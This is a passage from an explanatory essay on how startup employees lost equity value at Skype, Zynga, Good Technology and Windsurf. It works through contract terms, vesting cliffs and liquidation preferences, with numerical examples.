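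Lee had signed the agreement, and he did not sue. Primack (2011), in *Skype: See no vesting, hear no vesting*, thought Lee should have asked a lawyer to read it before he quit, but called the wording "intentionally incomprehensible". Two corporate lawyers told Primack that such terms were fairly common at companies owned by private equity firms, though usually only for top executives. At Skype, the terms applied to American employees who joined after the buyout, while many who had come from eBay could keep what had vested.

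Skype could have chosen not to use its right. A contract that let leavers keep vested shares would have protected Lee, but it would have diluted the remaining owners whenever Skype replaced someone. Requiring the company to pay market value for the shares would also have protected him, but Skype would have needed cash before the investors had sold anything. Skype could have avoided both problems by saying openly that nothing vested until a sale. Lee's payoff would have been the same, but he would have known what he was giving up by leaving.

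The clause may not even have kept people at the company. In the blog post *You Got To Be In It To Win It*, the investor recalls that when start-ups used similar terms, employees who understood them tended to leave because they no longer trusted their equity to pay out.

### Zynga's demands for unvested stock

Employees who stay can also lose equity. In November 2011, as the game company Zynga prepared to go public, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zynga's executives had decided they had given some early employees too much stock. According to the account carried by Fox News, the executives demanded that certain employees surrender some of it or be fired. Cifaldi (2011) adds that two employees hired lawyers to negotiate a settlement and reportedly gave up some but not all of their unvested shares.

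The demand put pressure on employees because anyone who lost the job would lose all unvested stock. Suppose the company asks an employee with 50,000 unvested shares to give up 20,000. If the employee refuses, they lose the job and all 50,000 shares. They may therefore agree even if the company's complaint is unfair, because they would keep the job and the chance to earn the other 30,000.

Mark Pincus, Zynga's founder and chief executive, told staff that the Wall Street Journal report was based on "hearsay and innuendo" and described the company as an ethical and fair meritocracy, according to PocketGamer.biz. GamesIndustry.biz's *Zynga CEO responds to "false" Wall Street Journal article* quotes a defence by Primack, who argued that Pincus could have fired underperforming employees and recovered all their unvested options. Instead, Zynga kept them in other roles and transferred some or all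 of those options to their replacements. Vested options were not affected.

If that account is right, the employees did better than they would have at a company that fired them. But the same threat also works against someone who performs well. As in the earlier example of five founders, people who decide that a colleague has contributed too little may gain from deciding so. Zynga sold shares at $10 each that December, and Primack (2011), in *Zynga's big IPO winners*, valued Pincus's remaining stake at about $1.12 billion. Transferring options to replacements would have brought Pincus no direct gain, though it would have saved Zynga from issuing new ones.

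The unvested stock rewarded continued employment, and management decided who stayed employed. A clause that vested part of the stock on dismissal without good cause would have weakened the threat of dismissal. Skype had offered one recruit such a clause in 2010, covering options due to vest in the following 12 months. But under such a clause, an employee dismissed for coasting could still collect a year's equity unless the company could prove cause, which is hard in team production.

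### Good Technology's sale to BlackBerry

Employees of Good Technology, a mobile security company, kept their shares but lost most of their value. The company's prospects worsened over about a year, as Business Insider's *Employees were so angry about Good's sale to Blackberry* and Mercer Capital report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2014 | Good files to go public |
| September 2014 | Employees' common shares are worth $4.32 each |
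| March 2015 | The board rejects an $825 million cash offer from CA Technologies |
| June 2015 | The investment firm Thoma Bravo offers $650 million, but no sale follows |
| September 2015 | Good, short of cash, sells to BlackBerry for $425 million |

The sale of Good Technology paid $0.44 per common share and more than $3.00 per preferred share. According to a stockholder lawsuit described by Business Insider, about $250 million would go to preferred stockholders and $40 million to common stockholders after the company had paid its debts and expenses. The amount for preferred stockholders was close to their liquidation preference, which was $267.4 million in the company's accounts.

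Some employees had also paid tax on gains they never received. Mercer Capital reports that, as late as August 2015, staff acquired shares and paid tax on values of up to $3.34 a share. At that value, someone taxed at 35 percent on 10,000 shares would have owed $11,690 and received $4,400 from the sale.

The board could choose when to sell, and according to the lawsuit, six of its nine directors came from venture capital firms that had invested in Good. Those firms had less to lose by waiting than common stockholders did. Judging by the payments, there were roughly 90 million common shares and options and 80 million preferred shares. If debts and expenses had been the same in March and the investors had converted their stock to common, the $825 million offer would have left stockholders about $690 million, or around $4 a share. Turning it down therefore cost common stockholders about nine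 tenths of their payoff, and preferred stockholders about a quarter.

This doesn't prove that the directors favoured investors, because their own firms lost money too and a successful public offering could have paid everyone more. The board declined to comment when the losses became public. The directors voted unanimously to enforce a voting agreement against the stockholders who had sued, on the grounds that the challenge was against the company's interests.

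The directors and related investment funds settled for $17 million, and Good's financial adviser, J.P. Morgan, settled for another $35 million shortly before trial, according to Beasley Allen. The total of $52 million, before legal fees, was more than common stockholders were due from the sale. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the sale had been unfair.

The contract rewarded employees only if the sale price exceeded the investors' preference. A separate vote for common stockholders would have let them reject the BlackBerry offer. But with only $0.44 a share at stake, they might have held out for a better offer while the company ran out of cash, risking the investors' $250 million. Investors who foresaw this would have paid less for their shares.

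Good could also have reserved part of any sale price for staff. Ten percent of the $425 million price would have been $42.5 million, mostly at the investors' expense. If such a payment goes to the managers who negotiate the sale, they may accept a low offer that leaves other common stockholders with nothing, as happened at Trados.

### Windsurf's two deals

In 2025, Windsurf, an AI coding company with about 250 employees, agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. On 11 July, Google confirmed that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and other senior staff, according to VentureBeat. ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* reports that Google agreed to spend about $2.4 billion on their pay and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. Google bought no stake in the company.

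Windsurf's founders and investors did well, but about 200 employees did not move to Google. Staff who had joined in the previous year received no payout, according to people familiar with the deal cited in *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid*.

Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* explains how this could happen. The licence fee went to shareholders as a dividend, but many employees probably held options they had not yet turned into shares. New employees usually have to stay a year, known as a cliff, before any options vest. Many contracts speed up vesting when another company acquires the employer, but Google had not acquired Windsurf. Carta says the companies structured the deal this way to avoid regulatory scrutiny.

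Windsurf's staff had therefore worked towards a sale, but the largest payment came from a licence and job offers. Google and Windsurf's leaders could choose that structure, and most employees had no say in it.

Days later, Cognition, another AI coding company, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf. Cognition said every remaining employee would share in the proceeds, according to Maginative. It waived the vesting cliffs and sped up vesting for work already done. Cognition did not disclose the price at the time, but 虎嗅网's *95后和00后组队，拿下3200亿估值* (2026) puts the price of the product, the brand and more than 200 staff at less than $300 million. A 0.1 percent stake that might have brought $3 million in the OpenAI sale would have brought less than $300,000 at that price, before subtracting any payments due to investors first.

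The remaining staff also moved to a more demanding employer, with 虎嗅网 reporting that Cognition expects people to work more than 80 hours a week and come to the office six days. But Cognition's value has risen sharply, reaching $48 billion in September 2026 (Riley, 2026, *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*). Anyone who received Cognition stock in 2025 and kept it may have done very well.

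Windsurf's option contracts could have protected staff by treating a deal as an acquisition whenever a buyer licensed the main technology and hired the founders. Options would then have vested early, and their holders could have shared in the licence fee. But the founders and investors who had to approve the deal would have received less. Such a clause could also have lowered the price in an ordinary sale, because employees whose options have all vested have less reason to stay with the buyer. And if a start-up with this clause licensed its technology to raise cash, then lost a founder to the same customer, it might have had to pay out money it needed to keep operating.
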